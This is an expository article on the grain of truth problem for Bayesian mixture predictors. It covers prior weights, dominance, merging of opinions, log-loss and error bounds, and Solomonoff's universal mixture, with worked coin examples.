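# The Grain of Truth Problem for Bayesian Mixture Agents

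## What a Bayesian mixture is and what a grain of truth means

A Bayesian mixture agent is an idealized learner that predicts a sequence of observations by averaging over a set of hypotheses, weighted by its current confidence in each. If the agent starts with positive confidence in the true hypothesis, its predictions converge to the correct ones. This starting condition is called a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is the difficulty of meeting this condition, especially when the agent must predict another agent that learns by the same method.

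### Hypotheses, weights and predictions

In the simplest setting, the observations are 0s and 1s that arrive one at a time without end. A hypothesis is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. We can specify a hypothesis H by giving the probability H(x) that the sequence begins with x, for every finite string x. The empty string must have probability 1, and H(x) must equal H(x0) + H(x1), where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 and by a 1. The probability of a 1 after x is then H(x1) / H(x).

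The basic example in Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, is a coin with a fixed bias θ. Under this hypothesis, each symbol is 1 with probability θ, whatever came before, so a sequence with k ones and m zeros has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵐ. Other hypotheses let the next symbol's probability depend on the past in any way. At the extreme, a deterministic hypothesis puts probability 1 on a single infinite sequence, such as 010101...

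The agent has a finite or countable list of hypotheses H₁, H₂, …, its hypothesis class, and gives each a prior weight wᵢ greater than 0. The weights sum to at most 1. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes the mixture as ξ (the Greek letter xi):

ξ(x) = w₁H₁(x) + w₂H₂(x) + …

Once x has happened, Bayes's rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight:

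wᵢ(x) = wᵢHᵢ(x) / ξ(x)

A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the observations a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. The agent's probability for the next observation is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by their posterior weights.

Two coins are enough to see this at work. Take a coin with bias 1/3 and a coin with bias 2/3, a pair that Hutter also uses, and give each the weight 1/2. Before any toss the probability of a 1 is 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/2. Suppose a 1 comes up. The 2/3-coin's new weight is (1/2 · 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, the other coin keeps 1/3, and the probability of another 1 rises to 1/3 · 1/3 + 2/3 · 2/3 = 5/9. Further tosses go the same way:

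| Observations so far | Weight of the 1/3-coin | Weight of the 2/3-coin | Probability that the next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 1, 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |

Every 1 doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3-coin and every 0 halves them. When there have been ten more 1s than 0s, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the mixture assigns the next 1 a probability of about 0.6663, very close to 2/3.

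Now suppose the coin on the table has a bias of 0.9. An average of 1/3 and 2/3 can never exceed 2/3, so the agent's predictions stay wrong however long it watches. Bayes's rule can't correct this because it only rescales weights, so a hypothesis that starts with weight 0 keeps weight 0.

### What it means to predict well

No such agent can end up predicting as well as the true hypothesis under all circumstances. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a construction, due to Shane Legg, that defeats any predictor. At each step, the next symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 0 a probability below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor then never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, while someone who knew the sequence would make no mistakes. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the agent's hypotheses to the truth.

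An agent can also predict well without finding the true hypothesis. For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a coin. Under hypothesis A, the coin is fair on every toss. Under hypothesis B, the first toss gives a 1 with probability 2/3 and the coin is fair from then on. If A is true and the first toss comes up 1, the weights move to 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B. They then stay there, because both hypotheses give the same probabilities for all later tosses. The agent favours a false hypothesis forever, but every prediction it makes after the first toss is exactly right. Because of such pairs of hypotheses, Sterkenburg and de Heide don't require the posterior weight to concentrate on the true hypothesis, only that the agent assign correct probabilities to future observations. Hutter likewise aims to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true hypothesis.

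Counting wrong guesses is too crude a measure of success, because an agent with a false belief can make the same number of errors as one that knows the truth. In an example of Leike's, 1s come with probability 1/3, but the agent never stops believing that the probability is 1/4. The agent and a forecaster who knows the true probability both always guess 0, so they make the same errors.

Log loss measures this difference. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome given probability 1/2 adds one bit of loss, an outcome given probability 1/4 adds two, and an outcome given probability 1 adds none. In Leike's example, the mistaken agent's loss is on average about 0.025 bits more per observation than the informed forecaster's, so its total excess loss grows without limit. Because the probabilities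 of successive observations multiply, their log losses add up, and the mixture's total over a sequence x is −log ξ(x). For the two-coin mixture, the total after two 1s is −log(1/2 · 5/9), or about 1.85 bits. The 2/3-coin alone would have a total of about 1.17 bits.

### Grain of truth, dominance and absolute continuity

The true hypothesis, μ, is the one whose probabilities govern the data. The mixture contains a grain of truth if μ belongs to the hypothesis class, i.e. if μ has a positive prior weight, however small.

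Dominance is what this weight buys. The mixture dominates μ if there is a constant c > 0 such that

ξ(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every finite sequence x.

If μ has weight w in the mixture, the inequality holds with c = w, since the other hypotheses can only add to the sum. The two-coin mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that either coin gives it, so its total log loss is never more than one bit above the better coin's (after two 1s, the difference is 0.68 bits).

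Absolute continuity concerns events of any kind, including ones that no finite number of observations could settle, such as "in the long run two thirds of the observations are 1s". The true hypothesis μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ if every event with positive probability under μ has positive probability under ξ. In other words, the agent has not ruled out in advance anything that could really happen. The three conditions form a chain:

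grain of truth ⇒ dominance ⇒ absolute continuity

Leike treats "grain of truth" and "dominance" as synonyms. They differ only if a grain of truth requires the true distribution to appear explicitly on the agent's list. Suppose someone picks the 2/3-coin with probability 0.9 and the 1/3-coin with probability 0.1, then tosses the chosen coin forever. This procedure defines a probability distribution over sequences that is not on the agent's list of two coins, but the equal-weight mixture still dominates it, with c = 5/9.

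Absolute continuity is weaker than dominance, as an example from Leike shows. Suppose the true process produces 1s with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears and then behaves like a fair coin, while the agent believes in a fair coin throughout. On a run of t ones, the agent's probability is (3/4)ᵗ times the true one. This ratio is about 0.06 after ten 1s and keeps shrinking towards 0, so no constant c works for all sequences and dominance fails. It fails only because of the endless run of 1s, which has true probability 0. With probability 1, a 0 eventually appears and the ratio stops shrinking. The agent therefore excludes nothing that could happen, so absolute continuity holds.

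A grain of truth requires more than giving positive probability to every finite sequence, even though the agent will only ever see finite sequences. An agent that believes only in the 1/3-coin gives every sequence of n tosses a probability of at least 1/3ⁿ. If the true coin is the 2/3-coin, 1s make up more than half of the tosses in the long run with probability 1, but the agent gives this event probability 0. The agent can apply Bayes's rule after every toss, yet its predicted probability of a 1 stays at 1/3 forever.

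### Strong and weak merging

Merging describes the agent's beliefs in the long run, whereas the conditions so far describe them before it has seen anything. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied several notions of merging, extending 1962 work by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

The mixture merges strongly with the truth if, with true probability 1,

sup over all events A of | ξ(A | x₁…xₜ) − μ(A | x₁…xₜ) | → 0 as t → ∞.

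Here "sup" takes the largest disagreement over all events, so the agent's probabilities for all future events, however distant, approach the true ones together. The phrase "with true probability 1" allows for sequences that mislead the agent forever. For example, a 2/3-coin could land 0 every time, but the set of all such sequences has probability 0.

Weak merging makes the same demand only for the next observation:

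max over a = 0, 1 of | ξ(a | x₁…xₜ) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ) | → 0 as t → ∞, again with true probability 1.

An agent that meets this demand for one observation ahead also meets it for any other fixed number. Strong merging implies weak merging, but the converse fails, and Laplace's rule is a counterexample. It sets the probability of a 1 after n tosses with k ones at (k + 1)/(n + 2), which amounts to spreading belief evenly over all biases between 0 and 1. For a coin with bias θ, the observed share of 1s tends to θ, so the prediction does too, and the rule merges weakly with every coin. But the event "the share of 1s tends to exactly θ" has true probability 1, while the rule assigns it probability 0, because spreading belief evenly over a continuum leaves each single value with probability 0. No amount of data changes that, so the largest disagreement stays at 1. Leike cites a proof by Daniil Ryabko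 that no predictor merges strongly with every coin.

Authors differ on which kind of merging matters. Sterkenburg and de Heide focus on weak merging, which they find more down-to-earth because nobody can verify an event that depends on the infinite future. Leike studies agents that act as well as predict, and to choose well they need accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions, which may be many steps ahead. An agent with a grain of truth achieves both kinds of merging, because Blackwell and Dubins proved that absolute continuity is enough for strong merging.

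### Where the phrase comes from, and its two uses

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. In March 1990 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer circulated a working paper, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, about two players who play the same game repeatedly. Each knows his own payoffs, holds private beliefs about the other's strategy, and plays a best response to those beliefs. A strategy gives a probability for each action after each history of play, much as a hypothesis about a coin gives a probability for each result of a toss. Kalai and Lehrer write in the abstract that beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player "assigns some positive probability to the strategy chosen by the opponent". They showed that under this condition the players eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only his own strategy. The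 article that Kalai and Lehrer (1993) published in *Econometrica* extends the setting to any number of players, and its abstract describes the beliefs more loosely as "compatible with the true strategies".

Since then, the phrase has had two uses. One is to name the condition that the truth has positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way for agents whose hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the agent. In this use, the condition holds or fails for a particular agent in a particular world.

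The other use, "the grain of truth problem", concerns a whole class of strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe it as the search for a reasonably large class that contains the Bayes-optimal strategies with respect to that same class. Suppose every player holds beliefs over some class and plays as well as those beliefs allow. Each player's opponents then have to predict the resulting strategy. If it lies outside the class, they gave it no weight, and the grain of truth condition may fail for every player at once.

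This happens easily. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the same result, gives roughly this explanation. Suppose we make a long list of strategies that the players might use. The best strategy for a player who considers every strategy on the list possible is usually not on it. If we add that strategy, the best response to the longer list is usually missing too. The problem has to specify a "large" class because tiny classes can meet the requirement trivially. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that any Nash equilibrium provides such classes. Each player's class then contains only his equilibrium strategy, so the players have nothing to learn.

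Wyeth and colleagues also distinguish a weaker and a stronger version of the requirement. Both concern a player's subjective environment, which is the game together with the other players' strategies, as that player experiences them. The weaker version requires this environment to be absolutely continuous with respect to the player's beliefs, whichever strategies from the class the others use, and requires the class to contain a Bayes-optimal strategy. The stronger version replaces absolute continuity with positive prior weight on every such environment. Wyeth and colleagues use the weaker version for players who know the game's rules and payoffs, and need the stronger one for players who have to learn them.

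## A mixture that contains the true hypothesis

In the simplest case, the agent only observes, and its fixed list of hypotheses includes the true one. Its expected total prediction error has a finite upper bound that depends only on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, its beliefs about the entire future also converge to the true probabilities.

### A limit on total log loss

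Take any hypothesis H on the list and call its prior weight w. The mixture dominates H with w as the constant, so for every finite sequence x

ξ(x) ≥ w · H(x).

Taking minus the natural logarithm of both sides turns the inequality round:

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln H(x) + ln(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −ln H(x) is the total log loss of a forecaster who relies on H alone. So the mixture's total exceeds H's by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

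This derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the limit holds for every hypothesis on the list, true or false, and on every sequence, even one that an adversary picks. The limit also grows slowly as the prior weight w shrinks. It is about 0.7 nats for a weight of 1/2, 4.6 for 1/100, and 13.8 for one in a million.

Bayes's rule gives the exact excess as well. The posterior weight of H is w(x) = w · H(x) / ξ(x), so the mixture's excess loss over H is

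ln(H(x) / ξ(x)) = ln(w(x) / w),

the logarithm of the factor by which H's weight has grown. A weight can't grow beyond 1, which is another way to see the limit. If H has lost weight, the excess is negative and the mixture has predicted better than H.

If the true hypothesis is deterministic, meaning that it puts probability 1 on a single sequence, it has no log loss, so the mixture's total log loss is at most ln(1/w). This limits the mixture's errors. If q is the probability the mixture gives to the symbol that comes next, then 1 − q is never larger than −ln q, so Hutter concludes that the sum of 1 − q over all time is at most ln(1/w). Leike counts wrong guesses instead. A wrong guess means that the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. With a prior weight of w = 0.01, the total log loss is at most about 6.6 bits, so the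 agent guesses wrong at most six times in total.

### From log loss to prediction errors

When the truth is random, even a forecaster who knows it keeps making wrong guesses, so we have to compare probabilities. Let pₜ be the true probability that observation t is a 1, given everything before it, and let qₜ be the mixture's probability for the same event. The mixture's expected excess loss at this step is

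dₜ = pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ) + (1 − pₜ) ln((1 − pₜ) / (1 − qₜ)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero if qₜ = pₜ and positive otherwise. Since log losses add up over time, the expected total excess is the expected sum of the dₜ. The limit ln(1/w) holds on every sequence, so it also holds on average:

E[d₁ + d₂ + …] ≤ ln(1/w),

where E is the average over sequences, weighted by their true probabilities. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, credit this result to Ray Solomonoff, whose own mixture ranged over all computable hypotheses.

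The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, which Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, list among the standard relations between distances of this kind. For two possible outcomes it reads (pₜ − qₜ)² ≤ dₜ/2. Adding up over all steps gives

E[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …] ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

*Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* has ln(1/w) on the right-hand side, without the factor of one half, because it adds the squared errors for both symbols. In the binary case the two squared errors are equal, so their sum is twice the squared error for one symbol.

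A sum of squares with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, so its terms must tend to 0. This proves weak merging using nothing more advanced than an inequality between logarithms and squares. Also, if the error exceeds ε at N steps, the sum is at least Nε², so the expected number of such steps is at most ln(1/w) / (2ε²).

### Three coins

Suppose the agent's list consists of coins with biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The true coin has bias 0.8, but the agent gives it a prior weight of only 0.01 and gives the other two 0.495 each. The total excess loss is then at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The expected sum of squared errors is at most 2.3, and the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 is at most 230.

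The table follows the agent through a typical run, in which exactly 80% of the tosses so far are 1s.

| Tosses so far | Weight of the true coin | Probability that the next is 1 | Error | Total excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 3.89 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 4.46 |
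| 40 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 4.58 |

The excess loss equals ln(w(x)/0.01), so it rises almost exactly to its bound as w(x), the weight of the true coin, approaches 1. The bounds on the errors are looser. If every toss moved the weights by the average amount, the squared errors would add up to about 1.7, and the error would exceed 0.1 for only the first 24 predictions, about a tenth of the number the bound allows.

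An agent that must bet on the next symbol also does well. Hutter showed that its expected number of wrong guesses exceeds the informed forecaster's by at most D + √(4LD + D²), where L is the informed forecaster's expected number of wrong guesses and D is the expected total excess log loss. Over 1,000 tosses of the 0.8-coin, the informed forecaster makes 200 wrong guesses on average, and the agent makes at most about 65 more. Leike proved a sharper bound of D/ε on the expected number of extra wrong guesses when the true probability always differs from 1/2 by at least ε. For the 0.8-coin, ε is 0.3, so the agent is expected to make at most about 15 extra wrong guesses over all time.

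These limits on errors hold on average, and a particular run can exceed them. Suppose the truth is a fair coin and the only rival is the hypothesis that every toss gives a 1, with equal prior weights. Lattimore and colleagues use this pair to show how badly a run can go. If the first ten tosses are all 1s, the odds reach 1,024 to 1 in favour of the rival, and the agent expects another 1 with near certainty. Its squared errors over the first eleven predictions add up to 2.2, whereas their expected total over all time is at most 0.35. But such a run has only a 1 in 1,024 probability, and the first 0 refutes the rival. The total excess log loss is then ln 2, exactly its limit, because the agent's gains during the run of 1s nearly offset its large loss on the 0.

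Runs with a large total error are rare. Lattimore and colleagues cite an earlier result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared Hellinger distance stays below ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ). The squared Hellinger distance is never smaller than the squared error used here, so for the three coins the squared errors add up to less than 13.8 in at least 99% of runs.

### Blackwell and Dubins's theorem

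The error bound concerns one observation at a time. For beliefs about the whole future, we need Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem that ξ merges strongly with the truth μ if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ.

QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem in three steps, using the ratio Zₜ = μ(x₁…xₜ) / ξ(x₁…xₜ). For an agent with a grain of truth, this ratio is the factor by which the true hypothesis's weight has grown.

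1. The ratio settles down. By the agent's own probabilities, the expected value of Zₜ₊₁ is always the current Zₜ. (An agent that expected its confidence in a hypothesis to rise should already have raised it.) A process with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that never goes below 0 converges with probability 1. The agent's probabilities assign this convergence probability 1, and by absolute continuity the true probabilities do too.

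2. The limit, Z∞, is greater than 0 with true probability 1. By the agent's probabilities, μ is what we get by reweighting each infinite sequence by its value of Z∞. Sequences on which Z∞ is 0 therefore have no true probability.

3. The remaining disagreement depends on how far the ratio still has to move. After the observations x₁…xₜ, the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true one, over all future events, is half the agent's expected value of |Z∞/Zₜ − 1|. As the ratio approaches its limit, this tends to 0.

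The third step is fairly easy with a grain of truth, because the ratio Zₜ can never exceed 1/w. Without a grain of truth, Zₜ may be unbounded, and QuantEcon's proof has to treat its very large values separately.

The proof uses the idea that if the agent and the true hypothesis assign different probabilities to a future event, observing the outcome shifts weight towards the true hypothesis on average. Once the weights stop changing, the agent and the true hypothesis must therefore assign the same probability to every future event.

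Strong merging matters for claims that no finite amount of data can settle, such as Leike's example that all ravens are black. Suppose the claim is true, and each observation is a raven, recorded as a 1 if it is black. After n black ravens, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). The squares of its errors add up to only about 0.64. However, its probability that every future raven is black is the product of infinitely many such fractions, which is 0 for every n. So a finite total of squared errors doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about the distant future. If an agent instead gives positive weight to "always 1", its probability for the general claim approaches 1.

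Beliefs about the distant future can also converge much more slowly than predictions of the next observation. QuantEcon simulated two agents watching a coin whose probability of heads is 0.65. Both agents spread their belief over all biases between 0 and 1, but one starts with a 0.11 probability of heads on the first toss and the other with 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by about 0.01, but the largest difference for any future event is still 0.23. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to this run, because each agent gives probability 0 to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.65. The two agents still come to agree because, by a different theorem, their posteriors over the continuous parameter take on the same bell shape.

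Agents of this kind also lack the fixed limit on excess log loss. Hutter gives the expected excess for continuous families. With one unknown parameter, it grows like half the logarithm of the number of observations. For the 0.8-coin, Laplace's rule has an expected excess of about 3.5 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.9 after a million, which in practice is hardly worse than the three-coin agent's 4.6 nats.

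*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for strong merging. The reason is that no data can raise a probability of 0, which is also why Laplace's rule does not merge strongly with a coin.

### What can delay learning

A low prior weight delays learning, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the inverse weight. In the three-coin example, the true coin's posterior weight matches the fair coin's after about 20 typical tosses. With a prior weight of one in a million, this would take about 68.

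A false hypothesis that resembles the truth can keep a large posterior weight for much longer. Suppose the agent has only two coins on its list, the true one with bias 0.8 and prior weight 0.01, and a false one with bias 0.79. It takes about 15,000 typical tosses to overcome the initial odds of 99 to 1 against the true coin. The delay does little harm, because the agent's predictions are never off by more than 0.01.

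The more serious delay comes from a rival that agrees with the truth for a long time and then departs from it. Let the truth be a fair coin with a prior weight of 0.01, and let the only other hypothesis be "a fair coin for a million tosses, then 1s forever". During the first million tosses, the weights don't change and the agent's predictions have no error. For the next toss, the agent gives a 1 a probability of 0.995, so its error jumps to almost 0.5. The first 0 after that rules out the rival and returns the error to 0. The error bound permits this because it limits the total error but not how late the error can occur.

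None of these rivals can prevent convergence, as long as the agent never drops the true hypothesis and nobody keeps adding new false ones. Whenever the mixture's prediction differs from the true probability, its log loss is higher on average than that of the true hypothesis, but the total excess is at most ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the truth. Lattimore and colleagues use a version of this bound that updates with the data. After any observations x, the expected sum of all future dₜ is at most ln(1/w(x)), where w(x) is the current weight of the truth. In the table above, this bound is 0.72 nats after 20 tosses and 0.02 after 40.

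The agent can't calculate this limit because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so Lattimore and colleagues construct one that it can calculate. They start from the expected information gain, which is the average divergence of each hypothesis's predictions from the mixture's, using the current weights. It is small when all hypotheses that still have substantial weight agree about the next observation. Dividing it by w · δ gives a number that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is never below the true dₜ. If w is unknown and the list of hypotheses is finite, the agent can safely use the smallest prior weight on the list. The resulting limit is very cautious. After 80 typical tosses, the three-coin agent can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error is below 0.05, when the actual error is about 0.000003.

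### Which sequences are the exceptions

Both weak and strong merging hold "with true probability 1", so there may be sequences on which the agent fails. Which sequences these are depends on the agent, so they don't form one fixed set of atypical sequences, such as a fair coin landing 1 forever.

Sterkenburg and de Heide first show that whether the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities on a given sequence depends on the other hypotheses on its list. If the truth is a fair coin, the list can also include a hypothesis that gives some infinite sequence probability 1. If that sequence occurs, the agent becomes nearly certain of each next symbol, although the true probability is still 1/2. This is possible for any infinite sequence, so no sequence guarantees convergence for every possible list.

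Their Proposition 2 goes further and keeps the list fixed. It shows that there are countable lists containing the truth such that, for every infinite sequence, some choice of positive prior weights makes the agent's predictions fail to converge on that sequence.

The truth is again a fair coin, now with prior weight 1/2. Time is divided into blocks, and block i lasts i + 3 steps. The list contains one false hypothesis for each block and each finite sequence that could have occurred by the end of that block. This hypothesis gives the same probabilities as the fair coin outside its block. If the data match its sequence up to the start of the block, it assigns probability 1 to the data continuing to match until the block ends.

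We now pick an infinite sequence on which we want the agent to fail. In each block, one hypothesis, the decoy, matches this sequence at every step except the last, where it predicts the wrong symbol. We give the decoy of block i a prior weight of 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺²⁾ and divide another 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺²⁾ among the block's other hypotheses. Together with the fair coin's 1/2, the weights sum to 1.

When the chosen sequence occurs, the decoy correctly predicts i + 2 symbols in a row with probability 1, while the fair coin gives each of them probability 1/2. The decoy's weight relative to the fair coin therefore grows by a factor of 2ⁱ⁺², which exactly makes up for its small prior. Just before the last step of the block, the decoy holds more than half of the total weight, but its next prediction is wrong. For example, if the sequence begins 0110, the first decoy is 0111, with a prior weight of 1/8. After 011 its weight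 is 0.55, and the agent gives the actual next symbol a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.5. This happens again at the end of every later block, so the predictions never converge.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the weights before the sequence is drawn at random. A fair coin almost surely departs from the chosen sequence, usually within a few tosses. After that, the hypotheses that could mislead the agent have only the tiny weights left over from the decoys, and the predictions converge. In Proposition 2, someone who already knows the whole sequence sets the weights. Each choice of weights fails on a set of sequences with true probability 0, but there are uncountably many choices, and together these sets cover every sequence.

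The limit on log loss holds even on the chosen sequence. The fair coin has weight 1/2, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds the fair coin's by more than ln 2. In each block, the agent gains enough from the decoy's correct predictions to offset its loss at the end. An agent can thus keep its total log loss close to the true hypothesis's and still make large errors forever, a possibility that only averaging over sequences rules out.

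The meaning of "with probability 1" depends on what μ represents. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that Blackwell and Dubins were both Bayesians, and that on a Bayesian reading the theorem describes one forecaster's belief that his forecasts and another forecaster's will converge. When μ is the true distribution instead, the theorem guarantees how often the agent will succeed across the sequences that the world could produce, but doesn't guarantee success on any particular sequence.

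Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that allowing only computable hypotheses might yield a guarantee with a fixed set of exceptions, but they don't pursue the idea. The weights in Proposition 2 encode the whole infinite sequence, so if the sequence is random, no program could generate them. Huttegger and colleagues study the case in which the truth and the predictor are both computable and give every finite sequence positive probability. They connect convergence to Martin-Löf randomness, a standard definition of what it means for a single sequence to look random with respect to a given distribution. Such a sequence must pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Their main theorem characterizes the Martin-Löf random sequences through weak merging, with the requirement that the sum of the dₜ be finite. The theorem applies to predictors whose expected total excess loss is finite,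 which the ln(1/w) bound guarantees for a mixture with a grain of truth. The truth alone therefore determines a set of sequences, with true probability 1, on which every computable mixture with a grain of truth converges.

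## Solomonoff's predictor over all computable hypotheses

Every guarantee so far requires the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list, so one remedy is to make the list very long. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are countably many programs, so every such hypothesis can have a positive weight, and the mixture has a grain of truth in every computable world. However, no computer can calculate the mixture's predictions, and a world that depends on those predictions can fall outside the list.

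### Building the universal mixture

A hypothesis H is computable if some program can calculate H(x) to any desired precision for every finite string x. Examples include the hypothesis that the observations are flips of a coin with a simple bias and the hypothesis that they are the binary digits of π. Hutter considers the class large enough for all practical purposes, since a physical system outside it would overturn the widely held thesis that computers can simulate any physical process.

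No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. A program might return sensible probabilities for a million strings and then run forever on the next one, and no general method can detect this in advance. Around 1970, Leonid Levin solved this problem by including the defective programs as well.

Levin's class comes from programs that read an endless supply of fair coin tosses and print 0s and 1s as they go. Each program defines a distribution ν, where ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Some of these programs stop printing. For example, suppose a program prints 0s forever if the first toss is heads. If the first toss is tails, it starts a long search and prints 1s forever once the search succeeds. If the search never succeeds, then ν(0) = 1/2 and ν(1) = 0, so half of the probability is missing. Such a ν is a semimeasure, which only has to satisfy

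ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), with ν ≤ 1 for the empty string.

Someone running this program can't tell whether the search will never succeed or just needs more time. Their estimate of ν(1) is 0 for now and may jump to 1/2, but it will never decrease. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below in this way, even if the program can't compute how far the estimate still has to rise. Levin's class contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures. It includes every computable hypothesis, and a program can list the class by listing all programs of this kind, including defective ones.

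The weights depend on program length. Fix a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, and let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The universal mixture gives ν the weight 2 to the power −K(ν):

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all ν in the class.

Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A program of length K comes up with probability 2^(−K), and no two programs can come up together, so the weights sum to at most 1. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their probabilities would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

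A program can also approximate ξ(x) from below, because running the listed programs for longer can only raise the estimate of each ν(x), and finding a shorter program for ν can only increase its weight. The universal mixture is therefore a member of its own class. Hutter also describes a simpler way to get the same mixture, up to a constant factor, by feeding random bits to a universal computer and taking the probability that its output begins with x.

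### The error bound

If the true distribution μ is computable, its weight is w = 2^(−K(μ)), so ln(1/w) is K(μ) ln 2. The general bound on squared errors then becomes

E[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2,

where pₜ is again the true probability of a 1 and qₜ the mixture's. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, credit this form of the bound to Solomonoff. Missing probability does not weaken it, because a semimeasure pays for what is missing with a higher log loss, which the bound already limits.

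If the shortest program for a world has 1,000 bits, the mixture's expected squared errors sum to at most about 347 over all time. The expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,700. If the world is deterministic, the mixture guesses wrong at most 1,000 times, or once per bit of the program.

No other predictor can do much better in all these worlds. Consider the 2^1000 sequences that start with some block of 1,000 bits and continue with 0s forever. Averaged over all of them, any predictor guesses 500 of the first 1,000 bits wrong. Hutter also compares different weights over the same class. Any alternative weights that a short program can approximate from below improve the bound by at most a constant.

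The bound can be far too loose for a particular world. One of Hutter's examples is a single picture repeated forever, where the shortest program for the picture has about a million bits. The bound allows for errors in proportion to that length. But after one copy of the picture, a very short program can produce the rest by repeating it. Hutter gives a second bound that depends on the length of this shorter program, and it shows that few errors remain after the first copy.

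The errors can still come late, as with the rival in the previous section that matches a fair coin for a million tosses. The universal mixture contains many such hypotheses. After n 1s in a row, the mixture assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next bit being 0, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. This probability is higher for n = 2^20 than for most numbers of similar size, because a short program can print 2^20 1s and then a 0. Hutter calls such values of n "magic numbers".

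### What the bound leaves out

K depends on the programming language. A program in one language also works in another with a translator in front of it, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to every K. A translator of 500 bits would add at most 173 to the bound on squared errors. The translator's length doesn't grow with the data, but it has no upper limit across all possible languages. Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator. He suggests putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence is never short. Sterkenburg (2026) is less reassured, noting in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any two universal mixtures of this kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

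The bound also requires the whole source of the data to be computable, though sometimes this matters little. Suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule is still computable, so the universal mixture dominates it, and the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant on any data.

A source that is only partly predictable is harder to learn. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives the example of a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already shown that the ordinary universal mixture can fail to learn even this pattern. Rescaling the mixture's two next-symbol probabilities to sum to 1 lets it learn every computable pattern of this partial kind.

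### Putnam's diagonal argument

The universal mixture is not computable, and no other choice of weights would make it computable. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

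Sterkenburg's short version of the proof applies Legg's construction from the first section to an arbitrary computable predictor. The construction always continues the sequence with a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Because the predictor is computable, a program can run it to generate the sequence, so the sequence is computable too. The predictor therefore loses at least one bit at every step on a sequence that a single program predicts perfectly.

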